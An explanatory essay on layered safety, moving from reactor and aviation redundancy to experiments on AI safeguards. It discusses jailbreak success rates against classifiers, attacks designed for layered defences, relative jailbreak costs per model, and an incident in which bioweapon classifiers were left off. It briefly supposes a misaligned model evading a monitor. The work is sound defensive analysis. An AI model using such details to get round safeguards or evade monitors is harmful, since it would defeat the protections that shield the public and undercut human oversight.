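Voting cut the failure rate by a factor of 19 compared with a single version, but the rate was still about 34 times higher than a designer would have predicted by multiplying the versions' failure rates. Part of the improvement came from outvoting the worst of the 27 versions. Without that version, the factor drops from 19 to 11.

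Littlewood and colleagues also found that nobody could predict how the benefit would change as programs improved. When they removed the weakest versions from Knight and Leveson's data one at a time, the benefit first shrank and then grew, at one point to 92 times. In the NASA data, the benefit tended to shrink as the programs became more reliable.

According to The Shape of Code's *Reliability via N-version programming* (2026), the question has become practical again because language models make it easy to write many versions of a program, and people have started to experiment with this. Versions written by one model probably have more in common than programs written by students 3,000 miles apart.

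### One flood at Fukushima

Duplicate hardware can also fail together, usually because something outside the system affects every copy. In 1982 a British Airways Boeing 747 flew through volcanic ash and all four engines stopped, restarting only after the plane had glided below the cloud. *When Failure is an Option* (Downer, 2009) recounts that the industry had thought a failure of all four engines so unlikely that it taught pilots to treat any sign of one as an instrument fault.

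The accident at the Fukushima Daiichi nuclear plant in Japan followed the same pattern. In March 2011 an earthquake cut the plant off from the electricity grid, and its backup diesel generators started as intended. Less than an hour later a tsunami came over the sea wall and flooded generators, electrical panels and batteries. Three reactors lost their cooling, and their cores melted.

The plant nominally had several layers of protection against a power cut. *The Aviation Paradox* (Downer, 2017) notes that the plant's safety assessments rested on mistaken assumptions about tsunamis and the independence of the backup generators. Adding generators in the same low-lying rooms would have made almost no difference, but a single generator and its panel on higher ground might have helped. The flood also disabled several of the nuclear industry's five levels of defence at once, because instruments,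 emergency cooling and accident management all needed electricity.

*Reassessing the safety of nuclear power* (2015) puts the damage at $166 billion and counts at least 573 deaths from the evacuation.

### Predicted and observed reactor accidents

In 1975 the US Reactor Safety Study, known as WASH-1400, estimated how often a reactor core would melt. It used probabilistic risk assessment, which multiplies the frequency of faults that could start an accident by the chance that the protections then fail. For example, if a dangerous fault occurred once in ten years and the protections failed on one such fault in 2,000, the core would melt once in 20,000 years. The study's estimate was also 1 in 20,000 per plant per year, according to a commenter on the blog Astral Codex Ten.

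The physicist M. V. Ramana compared estimates of this kind with history. In a passage that the campaign group WISE reproduces in WISE International's *Nuclear accidents and risk assessments*, he counts nearly 15,000 reactor-years of operation worldwide and severe accidents at five commercial power reactors. At the WASH-1400 rate, the expected number is

15,000 / 20,000 = 0.75

The five reactors were one at Three Mile Island in the United States (1979), one at Chernobyl in the Soviet Union (1986) and three at Fukushima. How wrong the prediction was depends on how an analyst counts them.

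| What to count | Number | Observed rate per reactor-year | Chance of at least this many if the true rate is 1 in 20,000 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Every melted reactor | 5 | 1 in 3,000 | 0.1% |
| Each accident once | 3 | 1 in 5,000 | 4% |
| Each accident once, without Chernobyl | 2 | 1 in 7,500 | 17% |

The last column treats each item as independent, which is clearly wrong for the first row because one tsunami caused three of the meltdowns. The second row is the fairest test of a worldwide rate, and it is evidence against the prediction but does not refute it. Chernobyl could arguably be left out, since WASH-1400 studied American plants and the Soviet design was very different. But an analyst who leaves it out should also leave out the years that Soviet reactors ran without accident, and removing those years would raise the observed rate somewhat.

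Ending the count right after an accident also makes the rate look high. About 400 reactors have run for some fifteen years since Fukushima, adding roughly 6,000 reactor-years without another meltdown. Including those years lowers the rate in the second row to 1 in 7,000 and the chance to 9%.

Other researchers make different choices. Rose and Sweeting estimated one core melt per 3,704 reactor-years. They had to rely on lists compiled by the *Guardian* newspaper and the energy researcher Benjamin Sovacool, because the International Atomic Energy Agency publishes no list of accidents. *Reassessing the safety of nuclear power* measures cost instead of core melts. It gives a 50% chance of an accident at least as costly as Fukushima every 60 to 150 years with 388 reactors running, or about one such accident per 34,000 to 84,000 reactor-years.

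The industry replies that engineers improved reactors after each accident, so the old record overstates the risk of new ones. The predicted frequency of core damage is lower for newer designs. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission's exhibit *Core Damage Frequency (CDF)* (2011) lists figures between 1 in 100,000 and 1 in a million per year for older designs and 1 in 100 million for one new design. Ramana quotes manufacturers' estimates of 1 in 1.6 million and 1 in 2 million for two other new designs.

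Evidence that the accident rate itself has fallen is mixed. Rose and Sweeting found little or no learning from past accidents, depending on the database, while *Reassessing the safety of nuclear power* concludes that accidents have become less frequent but more severe. Downer points out that if design changes make past accidents irrelevant to a new reactor, as the industry replies, they also make the years without accidents irrelevant. By the rule of three, showing that a new design melts down no more than once in 2 million reactor-years would take 6 million reactor-years without a meltdown, or 15,000 years with 400 reactors of that design.

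WASH-1400 may have been useful for its catalogue of ways an accident could develop, even if its overall estimate was too low. A forum post, *The WASH-1400 Reactor Safety Study*, quotes a claim that the study correctly predicted several details of the Three Mile Island accident that earlier experts had missed.

### When an added safeguard makes things worse

The political scientist Scott Sagan argued in *The Problem of Redundancy Problem* (2004) that an extra layer can be harmful, not just useless. He was responding to calls for more guards at American nuclear sites after the attacks of 11 September 2001, and he described three ways redundancy can backfire.

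Redundant parts can interact in hidden ways. Farnam Street's *An Introduction to the Mental Model of Redundancy (with examples)* reproduces Sagan's simplest example, an aircraft on which 40% of engine failures also destroy the other engines, for instance by starting a fire. Suppose the aircraft can fly on one engine and each engine fails on 1% of flights, far more often than real ones do. With one engine, the chance of losing all power is 1%. A second engine reduces it to 0.8%, but a third raises it to 1.2% and a fourth to 1.6%. Boeing used this kind of analysis when it chose two engines for the 777.

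*The Problem of Redundancy Problem* (Arms Control Wonk, 2009) retells a case from Sagan's earlier research that was much harder to foresee. During the Cold War, the US Air Force kept a B-52 bomber flying over its missile-warning radar at Thule in Greenland. If the radar went silent, the crew could tell headquarters whether an attack had destroyed it or only its communications had failed. In 1968 the bomber crashed about seven miles from the base. If it had hit the radar, headquarters would have lost both sources of information at once and might have taken this for a nuclear attack.

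Sagan's second mechanism is diffused responsibility, in which people may check less carefully when they know others are checking too. Norman (2004), in *With safety and security, more can be less*, suggests NASA's Genesis spacecraft as an example. It crashed in 2004, apparently because someone had installed switches upside down, although more than 100 people had reviewed it. Norman only suspects that the number of reviewers contributed, and they may instead have missed the fault because it was hard to see.

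The third mechanism is riskier operation, where people use up the extra safety by taking bigger chances. Sagan's example is the space shuttle Challenger, which exploded in January 1986 after unusually cold weather affected both rubber seals in a booster joint and they failed. The night before, engineers had worried about how the cold would affect the first seal. Four senior managers at Thiokol, the booster's manufacturer, dropped their support for a delay after a NASA official reminded them that the second seal was a backup.

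This reading is disputed. The official inquiry stressed pressure to launch on time, and the sociologist Diane Vaughan stressed rules and habits that had made a known problem seem acceptable. But the managers' recollections support Sagan, because one manager described the second seal as the answer to the engineers' concern. An AI company would make the same mistake if it gave a model wider access because a monitor was in place, even though the model's new abilities also made it better at evading the monitor.

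Sagan showed that these effects can occur, but not how strong they usually are. Bunn (2004), in *Thinking about How Many Guards Will Do the Job*, showed how much their strength matters by changing an assumption in Sagan's model. In that model, a single guard has a 75% chance of stopping an attack, and each additional guard lowers every guard's chance by 15 percentage points. Bunn instead lowered it by a fixed proportion. The table gives the chance that at least one guard stops the attack.

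| Guards | Each loses 15 points per added guard | Each loses 15% of the remaining chance | Each loses 5% of the remaining chance |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 75% | 75% | 75% |
| 2 | 84% | 87% | 92% |
| 4 | 76% | 92% | 98% |
| 6 | 0% | 91% | 99% |

No public data showed which column was closest to reality. Bunn added that guards might become more effective in larger groups, since some had told interviewers that they were hopelessly outgunned and would run away if terrorists attacked. He recommended measuring the effect in mock attacks, but warned that guards who know about an exercise may not behave as they normally would.

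Yellman (2006), in *Redundancy in Designs*, also thought that Sagan had overemphasised the pitfalls. Ghaffarzadegan's computer simulation in *How a System Backfires* partly supported Sagan. Adding guards backfired when some of them were secretly working for the attackers, and diffused responsibility made this worse. Riskier operation did not cause a backfire by itself, but it left the system more vulnerable to infiltrators. The simulation shows how Sagan's mechanisms could work together, though it can't establish how common they are. For an AI developer, the lesson is to test a new safeguard as part of the whole system, including the staff, before counting it as an improvement.

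### Why airliners became so safe

Commercial aviation relies heavily on redundancy, and its safety record is the best argument against being too pessimistic about layers. American airlines had 51 fatal accidents in 1929, about one for every million miles flown. Downer's *Book Review* of Carl Macrae's *Close Calls* calculates that the same rate today would mean more than 7,000 fatal crashes a year. By a 1998 estimate, someone who took one airline flight a day would have to fly for 19,000 years to reach an even chance of dying in a crash.

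The US Federal Aviation Administration requires each safety-critical system in an airliner to average a billion hours between failures. No test can establish this for a new system, so the official method is to test parts and multiply the results. Downer argues that this doesn't establish it either. The tests involve debatable choices, such as which birds to fire into an engine and how fast, and the multiplication assumes that parts fail independently. Yet jetliners have flown enough hours to check the predictions, which have mostly held.

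Downer's explanation is that the industry depends much less on those calculations than it appears to. Regulators know how earlier aircraft performed and judge whether a new model's changes will make it worse. This works because of three conditions:

- **Service experience:** thousands of similar aircraft fly for many hours a day, so even rare faults eventually appear.
- **Stable designs:** manufacturers waited until the military had used electronic flight controls and composite materials for decades before they put them into airliners.
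- **Learning from failure:** investigators spend years on a single accident if necessary. After two Comet airliners broke up in the 1950s, they traced the cause to stress at the corners of the windows, and manufacturers have used rounded windows ever since.

Each condition depends on the others. A lesson about one window frame is useful only if next year's aircraft has a similar frame, and engineers may need millions of flights to discover the problem.

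Concorde is Downer's example of an airliner that broke with the usual design. It needed new wings, alloys and landing gear to fly at twice the speed of sound. Only 14 entered service, and they made about 50,000 flights in 27 years with one fatal crash, a much worse rate than ordinary jetliners have. But a single crash in that many flights is statistically compatible with a true rate anywhere between 1 in 9,000 and 1 in 2 million flights.

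Reactors are a stronger comparison. There are only about 400, of several types and generations, and builders adapt each one to its site. Nuclear regulators therefore have to rely on tests and calculations, while aviation regulators can check theirs against experience. This is a good explanation of why two industries with similar methods on paper have such different records. But with so few industries to compare, nobody can separate the effects of Downer's three conditions from those of other differences, such as the simpler physics of a wing.

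Aviation's safety record also takes continued work to maintain. In January 2024 a panel blew out of a Boeing 737 in flight. Nobody died, but Downer writes in *What Boeing's Door-Plug Debacle Says About the Future of Aviation Safety* that the failure would probably have been deadly if the seats beside the panel had been occupied.

### What AI development has and lacks

AI developers have far more service experience than the nuclear industry. Models answer billions of requests a day, and companies can keep records of many of them. These records are excellent evidence about frequent, minor failures. They are poorer evidence about serious misuse, because a harmful answer that gets past every layer may leave no sign that anything went wrong, unlike a crash, which everyone notices. Developers most need to know how many of these failures they miss, and they can't learn this from service experience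 without further work.

Stable design is the condition that AI most clearly lacks. An aircraft maker keeps most of a design from one model to the next, but a new AI model can differ from its predecessor as sharply as GPT-6 Astra did from GPT-5.6 Sol. Years of safe operation with Sol would have been weak evidence that Astra was safe.

Developers could still keep isolation, access permissions and emergency stops the same from one model to the next, and so build up experience with them that they can't build up with refusal training. Releasing a model in stages resembles the airlines' practice of letting the military go first. Employees and vetted customers can reveal faults before the public has access, although they won't attack the safeguards the way a determined criminal would.

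Airlines learn from one another's crashes because official investigators publish what they find. AI companies also learn from failures, as OpenAI did after its incidents in 2026, but they mostly investigate their own incidents and choose how much to publish, so a rival with the same flaw in its safeguards may never hear of it.

Aviation also had two advantages that AI companies can't create through effort. Its hazards, such as birds and metal fatigue, don't adapt to an aircraft's defences, whereas attackers adapt to an AI system's defences and a misaligned model might too. And each crash was small enough for the industry to survive and correct its mistakes. AI developers can also learn from failures of limited scale, but for a catastrophe that must not happen even once, they would have to rely on near misses, experiments and calculation, which puts them closer to the position of the reactor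 builders.

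## Experiments that measure what AI safeguards add

AI developers can measure how much a safeguard helps by disabling it and trying to provoke harmful answers from the model. They can repeat the experiment thousands of times because the answers need not leave the laboratory. No reactor builder would run the equivalent experiment, which would mean disabling the emergency cooling and provoking an accident.

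### Testing with and without a layer

The experiment needs a set of harmful requests, usually combined with jailbreaks, and a set of ordinary requests from real users. The tester sends both sets to the model with the safeguard and again without it. The protection the safeguard adds is measured by how many fewer harmful requests succeed, and one drawback is that it may block more harmless requests, which the tester also counts. Both counts are needed because a filter that blocked everything would score perfectly on the first.

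Experimenters also have to decide what counts as a successful attack. In *Constitutional Classifiers*, an Anthropic study, Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2025) compared each answer with those from a version of the model without safety training, and counted it as harmful if it contained at least half as much of the relevant detail. In their automated tests, they also discarded attacks that failed even against that version, because any safeguard would appear to block a prompt that the model couldn't answer anyway.

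Sharma and colleagues then added safeguards one at a time and tried a sample of prompts that human attackers had written. The last column is calculated from their results.

| Protection | Attacks that succeeded | Share of the previous row's successes that still got through |
| --- | --- | --- |
| None | 16% | – |
| Refusal training | 14% | 88% |
| Refusal training and a classifier on requests | 2% | 14% |
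| The same, with a classifier on answers as well | 0.5% | 25% |

The classifier on answers was added last, so it was tested only on attacks that had already got past the other layers. The results therefore don't show that it is weaker than the classifier on requests. If the researchers had added it first, it would probably have stopped a much larger share of attacks, and the classifier on requests would have looked less useful. Dividing the credit fairly among three layers requires testing all eight combinations, and the study reports four.

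The percentages also depend on the sample of attacks. The attackers wrote these prompts to get past a system with both classifiers, and many had probably changed the original question so much that even an unprotected model gave no harmful answer. That would explain why only 16% succeeded with no protection. In a different set of attacks, described below, 86% got past refusal training.

### Why separate tests do not give the result for the stack

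Tests of single layers do not show whether the layers fail on the same demands. They also leave out the way the developer connects the layers. To save money, a company may run a cheap classifier on all traffic and send only suspicious exchanges to a better one. Suppose the cheap classifier fails to pass on 2% of harmful exchanges, and the better one clears 3% of those it receives. Multiplying the two rates gives 0.06%. But the better classifier never receives the exchanges that the cheap one lets through, so the true miss probability is

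0.02 + 0.98 × 0.03 ≈ 4.9%

which is about eighty times higher. In this arrangement a failure of either classifier is enough to let the harm through, so the pair does not count as two layers in the sense of defence in depth.

Testing the whole system is also the only way to find faults in the software that connects the layers. In Anthropic's first trial, a programming error let up to 128 more tokens (word fragments) reach the user after the classifier had flagged an answer as harmful. This made it appear that one attacker had found a universal jailbreak.

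Finally, experiments on layered safeguards have to include attacks designed for layers. McKenzie, Hollinsworth and colleagues (2025), in *Layered AI Defenses Have Holes*, found that ordinary attacks never succeeded against their layered filters on a set of catastrophic-risk questions, while an attack designed for layered defences succeeded 71% of the time. If attacks built for single safeguards all fail against layered ones, that is therefore poor evidence that the layers are secure.

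### Constitutional Classifiers

The best-known comparison of a model with and without safeguards comes from the same Anthropic project. Its classifiers learn from a "constitution", a list of rules about what a model may and may not discuss. For example, the rules allow recipes for mustard but not for mustard gas. Anthropic used Claude to turn the rules into many training examples, translated and reworded to add variety. One classifier checks the request, and another checks the answer as the model writes it and can stop it partway through.

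The main automated test used thousands of generated jailbreaks aimed at ten questions about chemical weapons. Anthropic's announcement of the work, *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025), reports that 86% succeeded against Claude 3.5 Sonnet with only its ordinary safety training, and 4.4% succeeded with the classifiers on. The classifiers therefore missed about one in twenty of the attacks that got past the safety training.

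Running the classifiers increased the computation needed to produce answers by 23.7%. The share of user conversations that the system refused also rose by 0.38 percentage points, or 19 conversations in the sample of 5,000. That difference is small enough to be due to chance, and the true increase could have been close to zero or about twice as large.

Even a small rate of mistaken refusals affects many people, because most requests are harmless. Suppose one request in 100,000 is a jailbreak attempt of the kind tested. Among ten million requests, the classifiers would stop about 82 attempts that refusal training would have missed, but they would also block 38,000 harmless requests.

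These users are not a random sample of the public. Sharma and colleagues found that refusals increased more noticeably for chemistry questions. Anthropic was later far more cautious about biology when it launched Claude Fable 5, a much more capable model. It blocked almost all biology requests and sent them to a weaker model, and it described the harmless ones among them as falling inside the classifier's safety margin.

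Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) announced a narrower classifier that cut these diversions by about 85%. The company checked that the new version still generally caught dangerous requests, but did not publish miss rates for the old and new versions. Outsiders therefore can't tell how much protection, if any, was lost.

### What human attackers found

Automated attacks are easy to repeat, but people can invent new ones. Before the automated test, Anthropic invited outsiders to attack a prototype and offered up to $15,000 for a universal jailbreak that would get answers to all ten forbidden questions. About 183 people actively took part. Sharma and colleagues estimated that these participants spent 4,720 hours in total (90% confidence interval 3,242 to 7,417).

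No attacker got all ten answers with even half the detail an unprotected model gives. When the researchers required detail similar to the unprotected model's, no single report answered more than five of the ten questions. Many of the best scores also came from weaknesses in the grading, so the attackers probably obtained less useful information than they were credited with. But the prototype was impractical because it refused about 44% of ordinary traffic.

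In February 2025 Anthropic opened a demonstration to the public, this time with eight questions about chemical weapons. No one got through all eight in the first five days. Four participants did in the last two days, and Anthropic judged that one of them had used a universal jailbreak. By then 339 people had spent about 3,700 hours trying.

The demonstration was easier to attack than a real product in two ways. Participants learned at once from an automatic grader whether an answer was good enough, whereas a real criminal would have to try the instructions out. Anthropic also left the classifiers unchanged all week, although it could have repaired them as attacks came in.

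The numbers in the two trials are too small to show that the prototype was stronger, even though it survived and the later system did not. If universal jailbreaks turned up at the same rate per hour in both trials, a single discovery would have had a 44% chance of falling in the second.

Nobody could have predicted the outcome from the automated test's 4.4% either, because that figure is an average over many attacks, and someone planning a weapon would use the attack that works. Sharma and colleagues illustrate why this matters with a simple model in which an attacker has a 60% chance of getting a detailed answer at each step of a task. With ten steps, the chance of getting a detailed answer at every step is 0.6¹⁰, or about 0.6%. The model assumes that success at one step does not change the chance of success at the next. A universal jailbreak breaks that assumption, because a trick that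 works on the first step will probably work on the other nine.

### A cheaper successor

Anthropic's researchers later built three more versions. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) compares them with the researchers' own copy of the original design. The first change was to judge the answer together with the request, because an answer can look harmless without the question. The second was to screen traffic with a smaller classifier and send only suspicious exchanges to a larger one.

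The final version replaces the smaller classifier with a probe, a simple formula applied to the model's internal activity while it writes. The model produces this activity anyway, so the probe adds almost no computation. The probe sends about 5.5% of traffic to a separate classifier, and the system then combines the scores from the probe and the classifier.

In the table, a serious vulnerability is an attack that got the model to answer more than five of eight forbidden questions in at least half the detail an unprotected model gives.

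| System | Computing cost (original = 100) | Ordinary traffic refused | Serious vulnerabilities | Attack queries |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Original design | 100 | 0.073% | 13 | 695,000 |
| Request and answer judged together | 150 | 0.038% | 2 | 226,000 |
| Two classifiers in sequence | 28 | 0.036% | 5 | 569,000 |
| Probe, then probe and classifier | 3.5 | 0.050% | 1 | 198,000 |

The reduction in computing is large and well supported. Anthropic's *Next-generation Constitutional Classifiers* reports that the final system needs roughly 1% of the computing used to run the model, down from 23.7%. It also reports an 87% fall in refusals, from 0.38% to 0.05%, but the 0.38% comes from a different test. Refusals fell by about a third compared with the copy of the original design in the table.

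The evidence for stronger protection is thinner. Per query, attackers found serious vulnerabilities in the final system about a quarter as often as in the original. But this comparison rests on only 14 discoveries, 13 in one system and one in the other. If the two systems were equally strong, a result at least this favourable to the new one would occur by chance about 15% of the time. For the comparison between the final system and the two classifiers in sequence, that probability is about 50%. The researchers also changed the rewards and half of the questions between trials, so the query counts are not strictly comparable.

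Nobody in the trial of the final system found a universal jailbreak in an estimated 1,736 hours. That is encouraging, but the result depends on who took part as well as on the safeguard. Participants in the previous version's reward programme also found no universal jailbreak, while expert attackers working outside the programme did, with substantial effort and automated tools.

### Do the checkers make the same mistakes?

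Cunningham and colleagues also ran several classifiers on about 7,000 exchanges from human attackers and compared how each one ranked them from least to most suspicious. The theory of layered protection depends on how similar such rankings are, which developers rarely report. Two separate classifiers ranked the exchanges more similarly than a probe and a classifier did.

For this reason, a probe combined with a small classifier let through fewer attacks than two classifiers combined, even though the two classifiers needed more compute. The result fits Littlewood and Miller's model of layers built by different methods.

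To calculate how much protection two safeguards give together, a developer needs to know how often both miss the same attack, and a correlation between their rankings does not measure that. Two classifiers could rank most exchanges differently and still both give a low score to one dangerous kind. The researchers also tuned the weight of each partner on the same attacks they used for the comparison, which tends to make the combinations look better than they are.

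The probe and the classifier were also trained on much of the same data, and the probe's labels came from another Claude-based classifier. If the written rules leave out a kind of harm, neither will have learned to recognise it. Using different methods reduces the mistakes that come from each method, but not those that come from the rules.

### Removing dangerous knowledge from the training data

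Classifiers protect a model only while its developer controls access to it. Once a company publishes a model's weights, the numbers that make up the trained network, anyone can run the model without the classifiers or retrain it. A safeguard for such a model has to be built into the weights and withstand retraining.

O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025), in *Deep Ignorance*, tested whether filtering the training data could prevent a model from learning dangerous biology in the first place. They trained models of 6.9 billion parameters, small by current standards, on either an ordinary collection of text or a filtered one. Their strictest filter removed about 8% of the collection by dropping every document that contained at least two terms from a list. A milder version sent some of those documents to a classifier and kept the ones it labelled harmless. Filtering took less than 1% of the computing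 used for training.

This is an unusually clean with-and-without test, because the models had the same design and the same amount of training. Measuring what the models knew was harder. On the public set of multiple-choice questions the researchers used, which covered weapons-related biology, always picking the longest answer scored 46%, well above the 25% expected from guessing. The researchers therefore dropped the questions that other models could answer from the choices alone, and added a version of the test in which the model could not compare the choices.

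On that version, the filtered models scored about as well as guessing, with no loss of general knowledge. They also resisted hostile retraining for 10,000 steps on about 300 million tokens of relevant scientific text. Methods that try to suppress knowledge after training failed more than ten times sooner.

Filtering failed when the researchers supplied the missing information along with the question, because a model can read and use a fact it has never learned. A second safeguard, circuit breaking, trains the model so that dangerous subjects disrupt its internal processing. This made the model bad at using the information even when the prompt contained the answer. Unlike filtering, however, circuit breaking was quickly undone by retraining.

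| Attack | Filtering | Circuit breaking | Both |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Hostile retraining | Resisted | Failed | Resisted |
| Information supplied with the question | Failed | Resisted | Resisted |
| Both attacks together | Failed | Failed | Failed |

The last row shows that the two layers together do not protect against an attacker who combines both threats. The first two rows alone would not reveal this, because the layers are weak in different places and the pair seems to cover each threat. Tests of combined safeguards therefore need to combine the attacks as well.

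The failure matters less if the model can find the information with a search tool. O'Brien and colleagues point out that a person could have used the same tool, so the model adds less. This is less reassuring for a very capable model, which might explain the material to a beginner or connect facts from several sources. The experiment could not test those abilities, because its small models answered questions about single facts and did not plan or carry out projects.

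The researchers also tried to strengthen filtering by training models on false statements about dangerous biology. This gave no convincing benefit and often raised the models' test scores, perhaps because even false documents familiarised them with the subject. An extra safeguard can seem sensible and still add nothing, which is a good reason to test it.

### The price of a jailbreak

A success rate counts an attack that took five minutes to find the same as one that took a month. Many attackers have limited money, skill and patience, so the effort needed to get past a safeguard is also a measure of protection. Human trials measure this effort in hours. In the trial of the original classifier design, attackers reported spending an average of 27 hours on each of four universal jailbreaks, while the only one against the next version took 100 hours.

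*AI Security Leaderboard* (Timm, Struppek and colleagues, 2026) measures the effort of jailbreaking a model in dollars. The researchers, from the non-profit FAR.AI, tested the leading models of four companies in July 2026. They collected 67 building blocks of known jailbreaks and assembled 1,000 combinations at random. An experienced attacker chose another 500. The team tried each combination on a few harmful requests and tested only the promising ones further. A combination counted as universal if it worked on at least 75% of the 72 requests in one of five areas: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear, explosive, or cyber.

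| Model | Universal jailbreaks among 1,000 random combinations | Among 500 chosen by an expert | Average cost of finding one at random |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Grok 4.5 | 63 | 385 | $58 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 18 | 231 | $278 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 0 | 0 | More than about $14,000, if one exists |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 0 | 0 | More than about $14,000, if one exists |

The two low prices are the total spent divided by the number of jailbreaks found. An attacker needs only one jailbreak, but must also pay to make sure it is reliable. Including that cost, Timm and colleagues estimate a price of $102 to $206 for Grok and $307 to $581 for Gemini, depending on the area. Biology is an exception, because random search found no universal jailbreak there for either model.

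The two high prices are lower bounds, because the researchers found no jailbreak. They used the rule of three to limit how common working combinations could be, then calculated how much an attacker would have to spend to find one. The bound depends on how much they searched, so a longer search without success would have raised it even with the same safeguards. The bound is $14,200 for all five areas on the two strong models and for biology on the two weak ones, so it cannot be used to tell which of these is best protected.

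The bound also applies only to the attacks and search method used, so somebody who knows a better attack could pay much less than $14,200. Experience can make an attacker many times more efficient. On Grok, 77% of the expert's combinations were universal, compared with 6% of the random ones. On Gemini, the figures were 46% and 2%. The expert found nothing against the two strong models either, but the study left out attacks that adapt to a model's replies. Timm and colleagues consider such attacks more expensive but particularly effective against the strongest targets.

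For Grok and Gemini, by contrast, the stated price is an upper limit. Someone with the researchers' tools can get past the safeguards for that amount, and there may be a cheaper way. Both kinds of figure apply to an attacker who already has those tools, so they exclude the cost of developing them.

When people checked 600 results, they found that the automatic graders had missed 24% of the real jailbreaks and wrongly counted 2% of the failures as successes, so the weak models may be weaker than the table suggests. On the other hand, nobody checked whether the harmful answers were correct. Neither problem is likely to explain a gap between hundreds of jailbreaks and none, and the ranking of the models stayed the same when the researchers varied their assumptions. *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026) reasonably describes the result for the strong models as "not a certificate of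 safety".

Safeguards differ in strength between companies, so an attacker can avoid a well-protected model, however many layers it has, by using another company's. Tests of a single model leave this out. If two models can give equally dangerous help and one costs $58 to break, raising the cost of breaking the other from $14,000 to $100,000 does little to stop an attacker who is willing to switch.

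### A bypass is not the same as harm

None of these prices shows what the attacker gets for the money. A jailbreak might yield only information that is already in textbooks, or it might let a beginner do the work of an expert. In a draft framework for cybersecurity, Anthropic proposes to grade each jailbreak on four questions:

- How far does it take attackers beyond the tools they already have?
- How many different targets or tasks does it work on?
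- How much effort and skill does it take to turn it into a working attack?
- How easily can an attacker get hold of it?

The scores add up to one of five levels, from 0 (informational) to 4 (critical), and each level is meant to be several times more serious than the one below. If the answer to the first question is that attackers gain nothing, the level is 0 whatever the other answers are, even for a jailbreak that is easy to find and works every time.

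A with-and-without test compares a protected model with an unprotected one. The framework adds a comparison between an attacker who has the unprotected model and one who does not. A safeguard prevents much harm only if both differences are large.

Anthropic's example is Log4Shell, a serious flaw in widely used software that became public in December 2021. If a jailbreak had got a model to find the flaw before anyone else could, it would have been severe. The same jailbreak would score 0 today because every ordinary scanner detects Log4Shell. The model does the same thing in both cases, but the tools available without it have improved.

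Two jailbreaks that each cost $300 to find can differ in severity. If one is at level 0 and the other at level 4, a developer with limited staff should fix the level 4 jailbreak first. Grading severity needs expert judgement, particularly about what attackers could already do, and a company grading its own product has a reason to choose a low score. The draft lets reviewers raise the level that the four scores produce but not lower it. This guards against the company's bias only partly, because the scores themselves could still be too low.

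## What deployed systems and incidents reveal

Researchers who test a classifier make sure that it is running and that every test request goes through it. A company with many products, customers and internal tools can't assume either. Someone may have switched a layer off for one group of users, or a new product may send its traffic by a route the layer doesn't cover. Records from real use can show these gaps and which layers failed at the same time.

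### Eleven months without classifiers

The clearest example appeared in Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published on 14 August. In May 2025 the company released its first models with classifiers meant to block help with biological weapons. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* (2026) reports that from then until April 2026, the classifiers did not run on any traffic from Anthropic's human feedback platforms, where contractors talk to models and rate their answers.

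About 50,000 contractors had access to the models, and they generated about 133 million exchanges. Most of the contractors could hold open-ended conversations. Outside vendors had vetted them, and Anthropic concedes that many vendors' checks were too weak to stop the people it worries about. It thinks someone planning an attack could probably have got a job with a vendor, for instance as a red-teamer.

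The cause was a single setting that Anthropic intended only for internal use. It turned off both the blocking and the record of what the classifiers would have flagged, so the staff and systems that review flagged exchanges received none from these platforms.

This was a common-cause failure because one setting disabled several layers that appear separate. In its February 2026 risk report, published during the outage, Anthropic listed real-time classifiers, offline monitoring, access controls and a bug bounty among its protections against such weapons. On the contractor platforms, the setting removed the classifiers and withheld their flags from reviewers. In the beta-factor model, all the failures of those two layers were shared. Access control depended on the vendors' checks. The bounty rewards people who get past the classifiers, so it was unlikely to reveal a place where no classifier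 was running. The models' refusal training presumably still worked.

The missing log probably helps explain why the outage lasted so long. When a working classifier breaks, the number of flags drops to zero and someone may notice. Here there had never been any flags, and a platform without flags looks like one where nobody asks for anything dangerous. A developer can guard against this by regularly sending a known harmful request through every route and raising an alarm if nothing blocks it. OpenAI is adding automated probes to its research systems to check that its controls work.

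Anthropic still had the transcripts, so it could search them afterwards. Claude Sonnet 5 read every message from the contractor platforms and flagged 1,197 transcripts as high risk. Of these, 757 came from Anthropic's own teams, who used the same platforms, and 378 came from deliberate red-teaming. Staff read the remaining 62 and a random sample of 30 red-teaming transcripts. They found a handful of conversations whose content could have both harmless and harmful uses, but no clearly concerning misuse. Anthropic considers it very unlikely that the outage increased the risk of an attack, partly because most of the conversations were short, and serious help with a weapon would take many exchanges over weeks.

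This is fairly reassuring, but staff read only 30 of the 378 transcripts in the red-teaming group, and a red-teaming job would have given an attacker the best cover. If all 30 were harmless, as many as 34 of the 378 could still be harmful, at 95% confidence. The search also relied on the judgement of Sonnet 5 alone, so the 1,197 would not include a request that it didn't recognise as dangerous.

Anthropic's February report left the contractor platforms out of its assessment. The company has now raised its rating of the February risk from "very low" to "low", and it expects there may be "other, similar issues unknown to us".

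Anthropic had already learned of another problem on the same platforms. In April 2026 an outsider told the company that a few contractors had obtained a key to models outside their assigned work. For about two weeks these included Mythos Preview, one of its most capable models, again without biological classifiers. Anthropic cut off the access within 90 minutes of learning about it, but by then it had been open for several weeks.

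### Coverage can matter more than accuracy

Let u be the share of harmful demands that never reach a layer, and let m be the layer's miss probability in tests. The layer misses everything in the first group and a fraction m of the rest, so its effective miss probability is

u + (1 − u)m

If 5% of harmful demands bypass a classifier that misses 2% of those it sees, the result is

0.05 + 0.95 × 0.02 = 0.069

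or 6.9%, more than three times the tested figure. The table compares ways of improving this invented system. The last two rows assume that the two classifiers miss demands independently where both are running.

| Change | Effective miss probability |
| --- | --- |
| None | 6.9% |
| Halve the classifier's miss probability | 6.0% |
| Make the classifier perfect | 5.0% |
| Halve the gap in coverage | 4.5% |
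| Add an equally good classifier with the same gap | 5.0% |
| Add an equally good classifier with an unrelated gap | 0.5% |

Halving the gap in the classifier's coverage helps more than making the classifier perfect. A second classifier is very valuable if it covers what the first leaves out, but a developer who controls both with the same setting gets the result in the row above.

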